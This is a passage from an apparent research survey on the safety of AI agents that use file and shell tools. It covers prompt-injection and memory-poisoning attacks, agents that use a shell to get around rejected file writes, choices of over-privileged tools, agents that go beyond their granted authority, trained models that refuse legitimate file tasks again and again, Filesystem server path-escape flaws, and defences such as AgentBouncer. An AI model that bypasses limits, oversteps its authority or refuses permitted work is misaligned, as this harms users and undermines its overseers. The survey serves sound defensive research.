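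The number of possible tool combinations also grows quickly. Ten tools allow 10² = 100 ordered pairs of calls. A second server with ten tools raises the total to 400, and half of those pairs combine tools from both servers. Most pairs are harmless, but a tester who checks each server separately will miss all the mixed ones. Halloran's 1,150 file-tool attacks don't cover them either.

*SafeAgent* (2025) considers the combination of tools when it generates risky tasks for agents. For a terminal alone, it lists damage to the computer's security and loss of data. With Twitter or Slack added, the risks also include leaks of private information, and with a banking tool, financial loss. It uses these categories to write test tasks, so they don't show how often agents fail.

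AgentLAB reports success rates for attacks that use planted content, in simulated settings that include email, calendars and cloud storage. One type plants instructions in the content an agent reads and links them to the user's task through a series of plausible steps. It succeeded against Qwen-3 93.1% of the time but never against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude did worse when the planted text was stored in its long-term memory before the task. Jiang and colleagues gave it tasks that it would normally refuse, and the stored text supplied false reasons to go ahead. The attack worked 38.8% of the time. RADE and TRADE also rely on text that the agent stores first and retrieves later, so they may still work on an agent that resists instructions on a page it has just read.

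### A shell instead of typed file tools

A shell is a tool that runs any text command the model writes. The Filesystem server instead offers typed tools, each with a particular job and a fixed set of inputs. A call to `edit_file` gives the path and the new text in separate fields, so the intended change is fairly easy to inspect. A shell command can combine several operations. It can also run programs, delete files and send data over a network, which the ten file tools cannot do.

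In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined three coding agents that have both file and shell tools: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They found that access checks apply to individual tools instead of everything the agent does, so when the file tool rejects a write, the agent can make the same write through the shell.

Here the tool, not the model, rejects the write. The experiments tested whether such limits hold and did not measure how often a model refuses. They show that adding a shell can make a limit on the file tools useless.

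Having a shell could make a model either more or less likely to refuse. A command that opens a network connection probably looks more like the hacking examples in safety training than an `edit_file` call does, so a model might refuse it more often. But coding agents use the shell constantly for legitimate work, and a harmful command may not stand out among dozens of routine ones.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

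An agent with both narrow and powerful tools has to choose between them, and many models choose badly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) measures this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, any of which can do the job. Three have limited privileges, and the other three have more than the task requires, such as administrator access or the ability to skip a safety check. The narrower tools can fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

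Let *p*(*t*) be the privilege level of tool *t*, and let *U* be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out. Choosing tool *h* is over-privileged if

there is a tool *l* in *U* with *p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*).

Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 55.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

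Errors made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a high-privilege tool. It chose one immediately in five tasks, after trying one narrower tool in 13, and after trying two narrower tools in 35, even though a third was still available.

Llama-3.1-8B's choices also depended on the kind of extra power the tools had. It chose a more powerful tool than the task needed in 74.1% of tasks where the powerful tools skipped a safety check and 72.7% where they had more authority, but only 28.3% where they affected more users or systems than necessary.

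The comparison controls for whether the agents needed the powerful tools, because two language models and then human reviewers checked that the narrower tools could do each job. But the tasks are legitimate, so the results measure tool choice, not refusal. For a file agent, the main worry is what happens after an error. If the Filesystem server rejects a path outside its allowed directories, an agent with these habits might try the shell next and get around the restriction, even without an attacker.

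Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) repeated all 544 tasks with eight models and added each tool's privilege level to its description. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 points. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect, so the improvement did not come merely from longer descriptions. But on most models, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried the standard ones.

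### One refusal test across several tool sets

The cleanest test of which tools make refusal hardest would be to give a model the same harmful requests several times and change only the tools. The multimodal study comes close to this. Its models failed to refuse 32.3% of the time on average without tools, 34.0% with only the zoom tool, and 38.0% with all four tools. This would suggest that a larger tool set weakens refusal more, but only if the zoom average covers the same models as the other two.

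Cartagena and Teixeira tested every model with six tool sets, one for each field. With neutral instructions, the average share of runs without a forbidden call was 56% for employment tools and 54% for legal tools, but only 21% for computer-systems tools and 20% for education tools. Claude scored 98% with the employment tools and 49% with the computer-systems tools. The computer-systems tools are the most similar to file tools because some of them read configuration settings and credentials. But each field had its own requests and rules about which calls were forbidden, so the tools may not be the reason for the differences in scores.

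*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses the MT-AgentRisk benchmark, which covers file, terminal, database and browser tools. It pairs each harmful conversation with a harmless one that uses the same tools, which helps show whether a model is refusing harm or just avoiding a certain tool. Comparing the four kinds of tool would still be difficult, because a harmful browser task usually has no exact equivalent in a database.

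File tools and a shell are better suited to a direct comparison, since a shell can do almost anything the file tools can. Researchers could send Halloran's 115 test FBAs to the same model with the ten file tools, with only a shell, and with the file tools plus several unrelated servers. The wording of the requests would stay the same, so a clear difference in the strict refusal rate would suggest that the tools caused it. The judge would have to check the model's tool calls as well as its text.

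## What does refusal training cost on legitimate work?

In the only direct test with MCP file tools, Halloran (2025) found that every model kept accepting nearly all legitimate requests, regardless of the method used to improve refusal. Other researchers found that some agents became much worse at legitimate work after being trained to be safer, including one that could no longer find a report in a folder. The training goals differed across these studies, and some tests of legitimate work were much harder than others.

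### The 171 legitimate file requests

Each model answered all 171 TB test requests ten times. The strict acceptance rate is the share of requests that a model accepted all ten times. Halloran reports near-perfect strict acceptance for the original models and for the same models with DPO, RAG-Pref or both.

This is unsurprising for DPO, since the training barely changed how most of the models treated attacks. The RAG-Pref result is more informative. Llama-3.1-8B's strict refusal rate on FBAs roughly tripled while it still accepted nearly all TB requests, so the model had not simply started refusing everything.

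The acceptance figures still need some caution, partly because of how Halloran chose the judge. If a classifier randomly mislabeled 1% of ordinary answers as refusals, about 10% of requests answered ten times would show at least one false refusal. Any answer that isn't a refusal also counts as acceptance, even if the model calls the wrong tool or talks about a file without opening it. And a perfect score on 171 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7% on similar ones.

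Halloran's 2026 paper has no TB test, so there are no published figures for how often models accept legitimate file work with SafeDPO or OPAD. This gap matters most for Llama-3.2-1B, which refused about three times as many FBAs with SafeDPO and RAG-Pref together as with RAG-Pref alone.

### Scores on conversation benchmarks

The 2026 paper uses two benchmarks of general conversation instead of the TB test. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a reference answer. A second version of the score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. In MT-Bench, a judge model grades multi-turn conversations out of 10. Halloran ran both benchmarks on five versions of Llama-3-8B, one with only supervised fine-tuning and four with further preference training. The table shows each score without RAG-Pref, then with it.

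| Version of Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-corrected win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 9.4% → 10.9% | 14.2% → 14.5% | 5.74 → 6.01 |
| DPO | 12.9% → 19.5% | 14.5% → 24.8% | 6.00 → 6.19 |
| PPO | 14.7% → 19.1% | 18.3% → 28.6% | 6.22 → 6.49 |
| SimPO | 10.6% → 18.1% | 16.9% → 23.2% | 5.84 → 5.84 |
| RTO | 31.3% → 34.3% | 36.2% → 37.5% | 6.54 → 6.83 |

RAG-Pref improved 14 of the 15 scores and left the other unchanged. It also beat ordinary retrieval on all 15. OPAD made every score worse and cut the RTO model's win rate from 31.3% to 9.6%. A developer considering OPAD for its good refusal rate on the smallest Llama model should probably check its answers to ordinary requests first.

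These results show that a prompt can include good and bad examples without making a chat model's answers worse, but they provide very little evidence about file work. The models had no tools, and the examples came from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chat responses, so the prompts contained no file attacks or fixed refusal messages. A chat benchmark with these examples can't test the concern about RAG-Pref, which is that a developer's request for a routine change to a startup file will fill the prompt with attacks on startup files and lead the model to refuse.

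Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested an approach closer to RAG-Pref by putting harmful agent requests, each followed by a short refusal, into the conversation before the test request. The models became safer overall, though in some cases safety fell sharply. They also refused legitimate tasks and got worse at using tools. All the examples were refusals, whereas RAG-Pref also retrieves legitimate examples, which may prevent some of these problems.

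### Legitimate requests that resemble attacks

A test of false refusals can miss those that refusal training introduces if all its legitimate requests are plainly harmless. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and refuses anything above 70. A request to summarise meeting notes scores 5, a request to add the user's own login key scores 55, and a request to add a stranger's key scores 60. If refusal training lowers the threshold to 50, the model correctly refuses to add the stranger's key, but it also refuses to add the user's own. It still accepts the request to summarise meeting notes, so a test made up of requests like that one would show no increase in false refusals.

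Most of Halloran's TB requests are of this easy kind. A better test would use matched pairs, in which a legitimate request and a harmful one differ only in the single detail that makes one of them harmful. The dataset has no such pairs.

| Legitimate version | Harmful version | What the agent has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Add a login key that the machine's records list as the user's own | Add a key that the records list as a stranger's | Who holds the key |
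| Search a program's logs for exposed passwords and report which files contain them | Run the same search and copy the passwords to a shared folder | Where the passwords end up |
| Add a line to a startup file that sets the default text editor | Add a line that gives an outsider access | What the line does when it runs |

The agent has to be able to find the deciding detail. Without the records in the first row, any model could only guess.

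Scoring by pairs makes guessing easy to spot. A model passes a pair only if it completes the legitimate request and refuses the harmful one. If it ignores the difference and refuses both with probability *r*, independently, its chance of passing is

*r*(1 − *r*).

The score is zero for a model that always refuses or always complies, and it is never more than 25%. Refusal training that only makes a model more cautious therefore can't produce a high score.

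No published test does this for the Filesystem server, but *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 matched pairs of tasks in 42 simulated MCP environments. In one task, an agent has to confirm that a presentation is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the altered version, the official register gives the year as 2025, so the agent should stop or ask.

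| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two leaders have almost the same paired score, but Gemini tends to go ahead when it should stop, while Opus more often holds back from a task it should do. A test of either half alone would have ranked them very differently. For Gemini, multiplying the first two figures gives 59.2%, about the same as its paired score, so its success on one half of a pair was almost unrelated to its success on the other.

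Most of these pairs involve missing details, contradictory instructions or broken tools, and hardly any resemble an FBA. Newer models have also replaced several of those tested. Only the design would carry over to file attacks.

*Lumen-bench* (2026) pairs legitimate and harmful requests more loosely, such as paying an authorised invoice and paying a bribe. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Claude Haiku 4.5 made any harmful calls in these pairs, so they would get the same score on safety alone. But Gemini completed all 110 legitimate requests, while Haiku completed only 61. The benchmark counts completions, so some of Haiku's failures may be mistakes rather than refusals.

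### One refusal, repeated until time runs out

Models trained to resist indirect prompt injection lose the most performance on legitimate work. *The Autonomy Tax* tested such models on 97 legitimate AgentDojo tasks involving office files, Slack, banking and travel, with a limit of ten steps per task. StruQ trains a model to treat marked-off data differently from instructions. SecAlign uses DPO to train a model to prefer safe responses when a planted instruction appears, and Meta has its own version of SecAlign.

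| Model | Training | Valid first step | Refused at first step | Unusable output at first step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
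| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 1.0% |

Models trained with StruQ or SecAlign failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of tasks, compared with about 3% for Llama without either. At that point a model has received only the task and the list of tools, so harmful content can't have caused the failures.

In one task, the user asked for the quarterly report in the documents folder. The untrained Llama listed the folder and had the answer in two steps. The SecAlign version replied that it could not interact with file systems, although its instructions described tools for listing, reading and searching files. It gave much the same reply until the ten steps ran out.

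The surrounding software made this worse. When a model refuses or produces something unusable, the software treats it as a recoverable error, reports the failure and prompts the model to try another approach. A model that has learned to avoid file tools will avoid them again on the next attempt, and each retry uses up a step. The SecAlign Llama ran out of steps on 36.1% of tasks. Retrying makes sense when failures are random, because if each attempt failed independently 47.4% of the time, fewer than one task in a thousand would fail ten times in a row.

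A false refusal can also come partway through a task. When asked to check a bank balance and move $500 to savings if it exceeded $1,000, the SecAlign version of Mistral looked up the balance, found $1,247.50 and then declined nine times to continue. An agent using file tools could leave a folder half reorganised if it stopped like this.

Some of the figures make the harm to legitimate work look worse than it is. Most of StruQ's failures were malformed output rather than refusals, and the StruQ Llama recovered from enough of them to finish 80.4% of its tasks. Meta's version of SecAlign did about as well as the untrained Llama-3-8B, although it started from a newer model. The researchers also added attack-like phrases to about 30% of tool results, which may explain some of the later failures but can't explain those at the first step.

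The paper's false refusal rates for technical documents call for more caution, because the researchers picked documents that the untrained model handled and a trained one refused. SecAlign's Llama refused 24.6% of the 61 harmless documents and StruQ's refused 70.5%, while the untrained model refused none. These figures illustrate a kind of error but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

This training targeted instructions planted in tool results, not harmful requests from the user, so FBA training may not do the same damage. This training may have done so much damage because of its preference pairs. In a published example, the user asks for the contents of a file that includes a planted instruction. The preferred response refuses to follow the instruction and never lists the contents, so the model is rewarded for not doing what the user legitimately asked. In Halloran's TB pairs, by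 contrast, the preferred response is always the correct tool call.

### Safety gained by not using tools

Training on harmful user requests can also make a model worse at legitimate work. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the AgentAlign dataset. The model became much safer, but it largely stopped calling tools. Its score on the multi-turn part of BFCL fell from 64.0% to 17.0%, and its score on API-Bank, another test of tool calls, fell from 85.6% to 64.8%.

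AgentAlign's developers had seen scores on legitimate tasks rise in two of three models. Those models may have started out weaker at tool use than Qwen3-4B, which left them less room to decline. The multi-turn BFCL tasks are also demanding, because the software compares the final state of the environment with the correct one. Sun and colleagues did not train a version on the legitimate examples alone, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the refusal examples and how much from the fine-tuning itself.

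Another of their experiments needed no training. They had agents complete up to 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request arrived. Llama-3.1-8B behaved safely on 5.7% of harmful requests at the start of a session and 57.8% after 20 tasks. All seven models improved, by 9 to 52 points, and their tool-use scores stayed about the same or rose. (The earlier finding that refusal weakens as tool calls accumulate concerned calls made while working on the harmful request itself.)

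They then replaced the agent's real work in the history with short, agreeable replies that made no tool calls. Llama's safety rate on AgentHarm rose from 35% to 91%, but its API-Bank score fell from 78% to 50%. The model had apparently learned from the history that a friendly reply was enough. An agent that does nothing passes most safety tests, so a higher safety rate means little unless the agent is also tested on legitimate work.

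### The trade-off on ToolEmu

In the DPO experiments mentioned earlier, Plaut trained the models for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other, and for both at once. Plaut scored safety and helpfulness separately, from 0 to 3, on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools.

Safety training proved durable. Let *a* be a model's safety score after helpfulness training alone, *b* its score after safety training alone, and *c* its score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The share of the safety gain that persists is

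(*c* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*).

On average, 84% of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training. For example, a safety score that had risen from 1.0 to 2.5 would fall to 2.26. When the order was reversed, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training, depending on the training settings. A model made too cautious may therefore be hard to loosen up afterwards. However, Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was simply weak.

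Across all the training runs, models that gained more safety usually lost more helpfulness, and the changes fell close to a single line (*R*² = 0.77). Training for both at once resulted in the same tradeoff.

How the benchmark scores behaviour explains part of this.

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
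| Offers the user clear options and waits | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

In one task, a user asked for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without saying how much. The original Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Hardly any doctor would prefer the guess, even though it scored a point higher on helpfulness.

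The last row shows that a trade-off isn't inevitable. GPT-5 came fairly close to that row's scores, with 2.62 for safety and 2.49 for helpfulness according to one judge, while the untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.39 and 2.25. Plaut's training data included trajectories from GPT-5 and similar models, yet the smaller models did not learn to match them. Training for both goals at once used far fewer pairs (2,093 or 3,580, depending on the judge) than training for either goal alone (more than 10,000). With more data, the models might have improved on one goal without losing as much on the other.

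### Why the results disagree

| Study | What the training favoured | How it tested legitimate work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halloran, DPO | Refusing FBAs, correct calls on TB requests | Single answers to easy file requests | Near-perfect acceptance |
| Sun and colleagues | Refusing harmful tasks, completing legitimate ones | Multi-turn tool tasks | 64.0% → 17.0% |
| *The Autonomy Tax*, SecAlign on Llama | Rejecting planted instructions | Tasks of up to ten steps | 86.6% → 63.9% |
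| Plaut | Avoiding risky actions on mostly legitimate tasks | Simulated multi-step tasks | Helpfulness fell as safety rose |

False refusals add up over longer tasks. If a model has a 2% chance of falsely refusing at each step and never recovers, it will accept 98% of single requests but finish only 82% of ten-step tasks. Halloran's test counts single answers, so it would miss most of that loss.

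Halloran's DPO training also used a very low learning rate, a hundredth of the one Plaut used with adapters of the same size. Halloran's models may have stayed useful mainly because the training changed them little. If so, stronger training that made them refuse more FBAs could also make them less useful. RAG-Pref is the exception because it greatly increased refusals with no visible loss of usefulness, but that result covers only legitimate requests that look nothing like the attacks.

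Model size and quality probably matter as well. The worst losses here are all in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Claude Mythos 5.1, a current commercial model, refused most malicious coding requests in Anthropic's tests and still completed nearly all of the permitted security work. A capable model can evidently refuse harmful requests with little loss of legitimate work when the purpose of a request is fairly clear from its text, as it was in those tests. Nobody has published the same comparison for routine-sounding changes to a user's files.

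## Can permission limits replace refusal?

Permission limits can block many harmful file operations even when the model would carry them out. They can't block a harmful request that stays within the user's own permissions, and FBAs often do. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) makes the most direct case for relying on limits anyway. Li and Zhao also wrote *The Autonomy Tax*, on how defence training damages agents' legitimate work.

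### The argument against refusal training

Li and Zhao call refusal training for agents a category error. When a chatbot writes something harmful, the harm is in the text, so the model can prevent it by not writing the text, and developers can label examples of harmful text and train on them. Whether a tool call is harmful depends on facts outside the call. Deleting a user's account may be routine maintenance or sabotage, depending on what the person in charge allowed and who gave the instruction.

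Let auth(*a*) be the authority that an action *a* uses, and let *A* be the authority that the user granted. The action oversteps when

auth(*a*) ⊄ *A*.

Li and Zhao argue that training can't teach the model to stay within *A* because the model is never given *A*. The model can only learn surface features that tend to accompany danger. They conclude that software outside the model must hold *A* and check each call against it before the call runs. The software would then permit the call, narrow it or refer it to a human.

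The underlying principle is least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. Li and Zhao trace it to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, and treat refusal as the extreme case in which the agent is not permitted to do anything.

They also see an argument for removing defence training from models altogether. In one of their examples, a planted instruction asks an agent to delete a user's account as part of a supposed test. The original model refused, but a version trained to resist planted instructions carried out such attacks 78% of the time. This is good evidence that some defence training backfires, but not that all of it must. FATE, which trains agents on repairs of their own failures, made them harder to hijack and better at finishing users' tasks.

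### Three criteria for one edit

Li and Zhao propose judging an action by whether it accomplishes what the user intended (competence), stays within the granted authority (restraint), and avoids obeying a malicious request or a planted instruction (resistance).

Suppose the developer from the earlier example asks an agent to raise the web shop's database timeout to 60 seconds, and an attacker has planted a comment in the settings file.

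| What the agent does | Competence | Restraint | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the timeout to 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses the request | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sets the timeout to 60 and also rewrites a colleague's settings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sets the timeout to 1, as the comment instructs | No | Yes | No |
| Sets the timeout to 60 and adds the attacker's login key, as the comment instructs | Yes | No | No |

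A test that records only whether the agent refused this legitimate request would count every row except the second as a success. Li and Zhao are right that such a test misses overstepping.

Li and Zhao's three criteria work less well when the user is the attacker. If an intruder at the keyboard asks for a login key, competence requires accomplishing the user's intent, while resistance requires not obeying a malicious request, so no response can satisfy both. Because a response must meet all three criteria, even a correct refusal fails.

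The proposed check wouldn't catch this request either. It compares the action with the permissions granted and checks where the instruction came from. The intruder's instruction arrives through the user's channel, and the user's account is allowed to edit its own login keys.

### How much authority a prompt can carry

A developer can list the permitted folders and operations in the system prompt, a company can add its policies, and the agent can ask the user when in doubt. The claim that the model's input doesn't show what the agent is authorized to do is therefore too strong.

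*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in areas such as banking, healthcare and email. It compared the tools each model called with the smallest set that would satisfy the request's literal wording. The models kept almost exactly to that set when requests were precise, but used about 2.7 times the necessary scope when requests were vague. Listing the exact permitted tools in the prompt greatly reduced the extra calls, and the models still called the tools they needed.

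Those lists came from the benchmark's answer key, though, and a real developer would have to work out in advance what each request needs. In a second method, which needed no list, the model wrote a justification for each planned call, and the software dropped the calls that the request didn't justify. This cut unnecessary access to private data by 43%.

Telling an agent how powerful its tools are has a similar partial effect. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, the best result came from combining privilege labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool. One model's share of tasks completed without an over-powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. The model could still ignore the labels, and the study recommends using them in addition to enforced limits.

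Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how well agents keep to limits expressed in ordinary instructions. In a typical case, a user asks which emails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some of them. The researchers deliberately left such actions possible in the test software, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to do so.

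Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and the software around it. More reasoning effort made almost no difference. Ordinary pressures led to overstepping more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%). *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) focuses on one such pressure, using 648 tasks, each with a slow permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut.

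So a model can read at least part of *A* and usually stays within it, and training could improve on this. But it oversteps in about one run in five, which is far too often for a prompt to be the only barrier. A limit enforced in software holds even when the model misreads its instructions.

### Harm inside the permitted area

Halloran regards refusal as the first line of defence, and Radosevich and Halloran's demonstrations of April 2025 show why permission limits alone may not be enough. They had set the Filesystem server's allowed directory to the user's entire home folder, which contains the terminal's startup file and the list of login keys. A check against the server's limits would therefore have approved all the harmful edits to those files.

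Limiting the agent to the web shop's folder would have helped a great deal, because the agent couldn't have reached the startup file or the login keys. It could still have read passwords in the shop's settings or added hostile code to a script that the developer runs every day. Users also sometimes want help with a startup file, and then they have to give the agent access to it.

Radosevich and Halloran want models to refuse harmful requests, and they also want server developers to design around the attacks their tools make possible. Li and Zhao list specifying authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem. For permission limits to replace refusal on the login-key request, the grant would have to name the exact keys the user may add, and few people would write one that detailed.

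### Allowed directories and two ways out of them

Whoever starts the Filesystem server can list the folders it may use, according to its documentation on Glama. For each call, the server works out the full path and checks that it lies in one of those folders. If the path is a symbolic link (a file-system entry that points to another location), it also checks where the link leads. For a new file, it checks the folder that will contain it.

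The application can also supply the folders through the Roots feature, which is deprecated. Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots* now tells developers to give the server its paths directly. With either method, the server's own code has to keep it inside the folders. The protocol doesn't enforce Roots, which its specification calls "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism".

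That code had two serious flaws until July 2025, as Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, explains:

- **CVE-2025-53110.** The server checked only whether a path began with the same characters as an allowed folder's path. It therefore also accepted a neighbouring folder with a longer name that started the same way, and an attacker could read and change the files there.
- **CVE-2025-53109.** The server noticed when a symbolic link led outside the allowed folders, but a mistake in its error handling then let the call through. An attacker could reach any file that the server's account could. Beber used this to make a program run at the user's next login.

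The second flaw was worse because it gave access to the whole disk, but it also required a link in the right place. None of the ten file tools can create a link, so an attacker needed another way to make one, such as an account on the same machine.

Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released the fix on 1 July, so for at least three months a careful user could set a narrow limit that the software failed to enforce. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) list 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 as the fixed versions.

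In Beber's tests, Claude worked in a forbidden folder, then looked up its allowed directories again and remarked that it might have found a security vulnerability. If it had checked before making the call, it could have caught a mistake that the server missed.

Even a correct check covers only calls to the Filesystem server, so a shell in the same session may still get around it.

### AgentBouncer's checks on system calls

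Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, close that gap by checking system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system when they open a file, start another program or use the network. File tools and shells both depend on them. AgentBouncer pauses each call before it takes effect and decides in up to three stages:

1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same call and for a match among 60 fixed rules, which allow common operations such as running standard system programs.
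2. If neither applies, it checks whether an earlier approval covers everything in the same folder.
3. If the call is still undecided, a language model judges whether it is safe and whether the task needs it.

The judging model receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for the call. It denies unsafe calls even if the task seems to need them. When it is unclear whether the task needs a call, the model requires higher confidence that the call is safe before allowing it. A denied call returns a permission error, so the agent can continue with the rest of its work.

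Joos and Pradel tested this with an agent that fixes real software bugs through a shell. They created 340 attacks by delivering each of 85 harmful goals in four ways: through an instruction added to the task, a malicious tool, a planted script, and hostile code in the project. The table compares AgentBouncer with other defences, including AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to tool calls; LlamaGuard-Tool, which classifies each tool call as safe or unsafe; and AgentSentinel, which stops a program after it does something harmful.

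| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Legitimate tool calls that failed because of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer with fixed rules only | 0% | 8.24% | 13.91% |

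The last row is the best evidence here on strict permission limits. Without the judging model, AgentBouncer denied everything outside its 60 rules. That stopped every attack, but the agent could no longer save changes to the code. It completed a few tasks only because the test accepted a fix submitted as text.

The full system wrongly denied at least one system call in 3.42% of legitimate tool calls, but its failure rate was only 0.25% because most programs recovered from the error. The judging model made only 7.8 of the 28,167 decisions in an average task, but checking still increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds.

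Most of the 36 successful attacks took a step that isn't clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a sensitive file. Attempts to write malicious code to the terminal's startup file are closer to the FBAs in Halloran's tests. They succeeded in 5 of 20 cases, because the judging model often lacked the context to tell what the write would do. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 11% to 47%. Such writes might be easier to judge with the Filesystem server, because the judging model sees the tool call, and an `edit_file` call includes the new text.

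AgentBouncer's larger limitation is that it assumes an honest user. Joos and Pradel explain that it should allow a change to a startup file when the user's task calls for one and deny the same change when the task is to update a project's description. In an FBA, the user's task itself calls for the harmful change. AgentBouncer should still deny an openly dangerous call, but it can't determine any better than the agent whose login key the user is adding. Attacks that came with a justification in the user's task also succeeded twice as often as the others (14.12% compared with 7.06%).

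### Scanners and user approval

Scanners look for weaknesses in a server before anyone uses it. Radosevich and Halloran built one, McpSafetyScanner, that uses several language-model agents. One examines the server's tools for possible attacks, another searches for similar known problems and fixes, and a third writes a report. On the servers from their attack demonstrations, the scanner took less than a minute and identified the routes the attacks had used. Its recommendations included limiting the writing tools to certain folders and monitoring changes to critical files.

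Two reports on servers with known problems give little evidence of how often the scanner misses problems or raises false alarms. A scan also doesn't block anything at run time. It can warn that `edit_file` could plant code in a startup file, but so could any tool that edits text files. Scanners are more useful for finding servers with faulty or malicious code. Halloran also describes a monitor that can intervene during a task by applying fixed rules to the traffic between a model and its servers.

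User approval works best against planted instructions and mistakes. An honest user who sees an unexpected request to edit the login keys can stop it. In the study of ordinary instructions, agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference may be partly because agents asked on some kinds of tasks more than others. The simulated user also always rejected forbidden actions, whereas a real user who has seen many requests may approve one without reading it.

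Approval does nothing against an intruder at an unlocked computer, who will simply approve the request.

### What each layer stops

The table shows how these layers apply to three harmful requests if the Filesystem server may use only the web shop's folder, the agent has no shell, and the login keys are in the home folder.

| Layer | An intruder asks the agent to add a login key | Text planted in a project file asks for the same thing | An intruder asks for passwords from the shop's own logs |
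|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Sometimes stops it | Sometimes stops it | Sometimes stops it |
| Allowed directories | Stop it | Stop it | Miss it |
| AgentBouncer | May miss it, since the task calls for the edit | Probably stops it | Probably misses it |
| Server scanner | Can warn in advance | Can warn in advance | Can warn in advance |
| User approval | Misses it | Stops it if the user reads the request | Misses it |

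These entries are inferences from how each layer works, because no published test has run Halloran's FBAs against every layer. If the user allows access to the whole home folder, as in the 2025 demonstrations, the directory limit blocks none of the three requests.

The password request is the hardest to stop with permissions, because the developer needs the agent to read those same logs when something breaks. Removing the passwords from the logs would work better than any of the layers. Where that isn't possible, the model's refusal is the main protection left, and the model will sometimes refuse the developer too.
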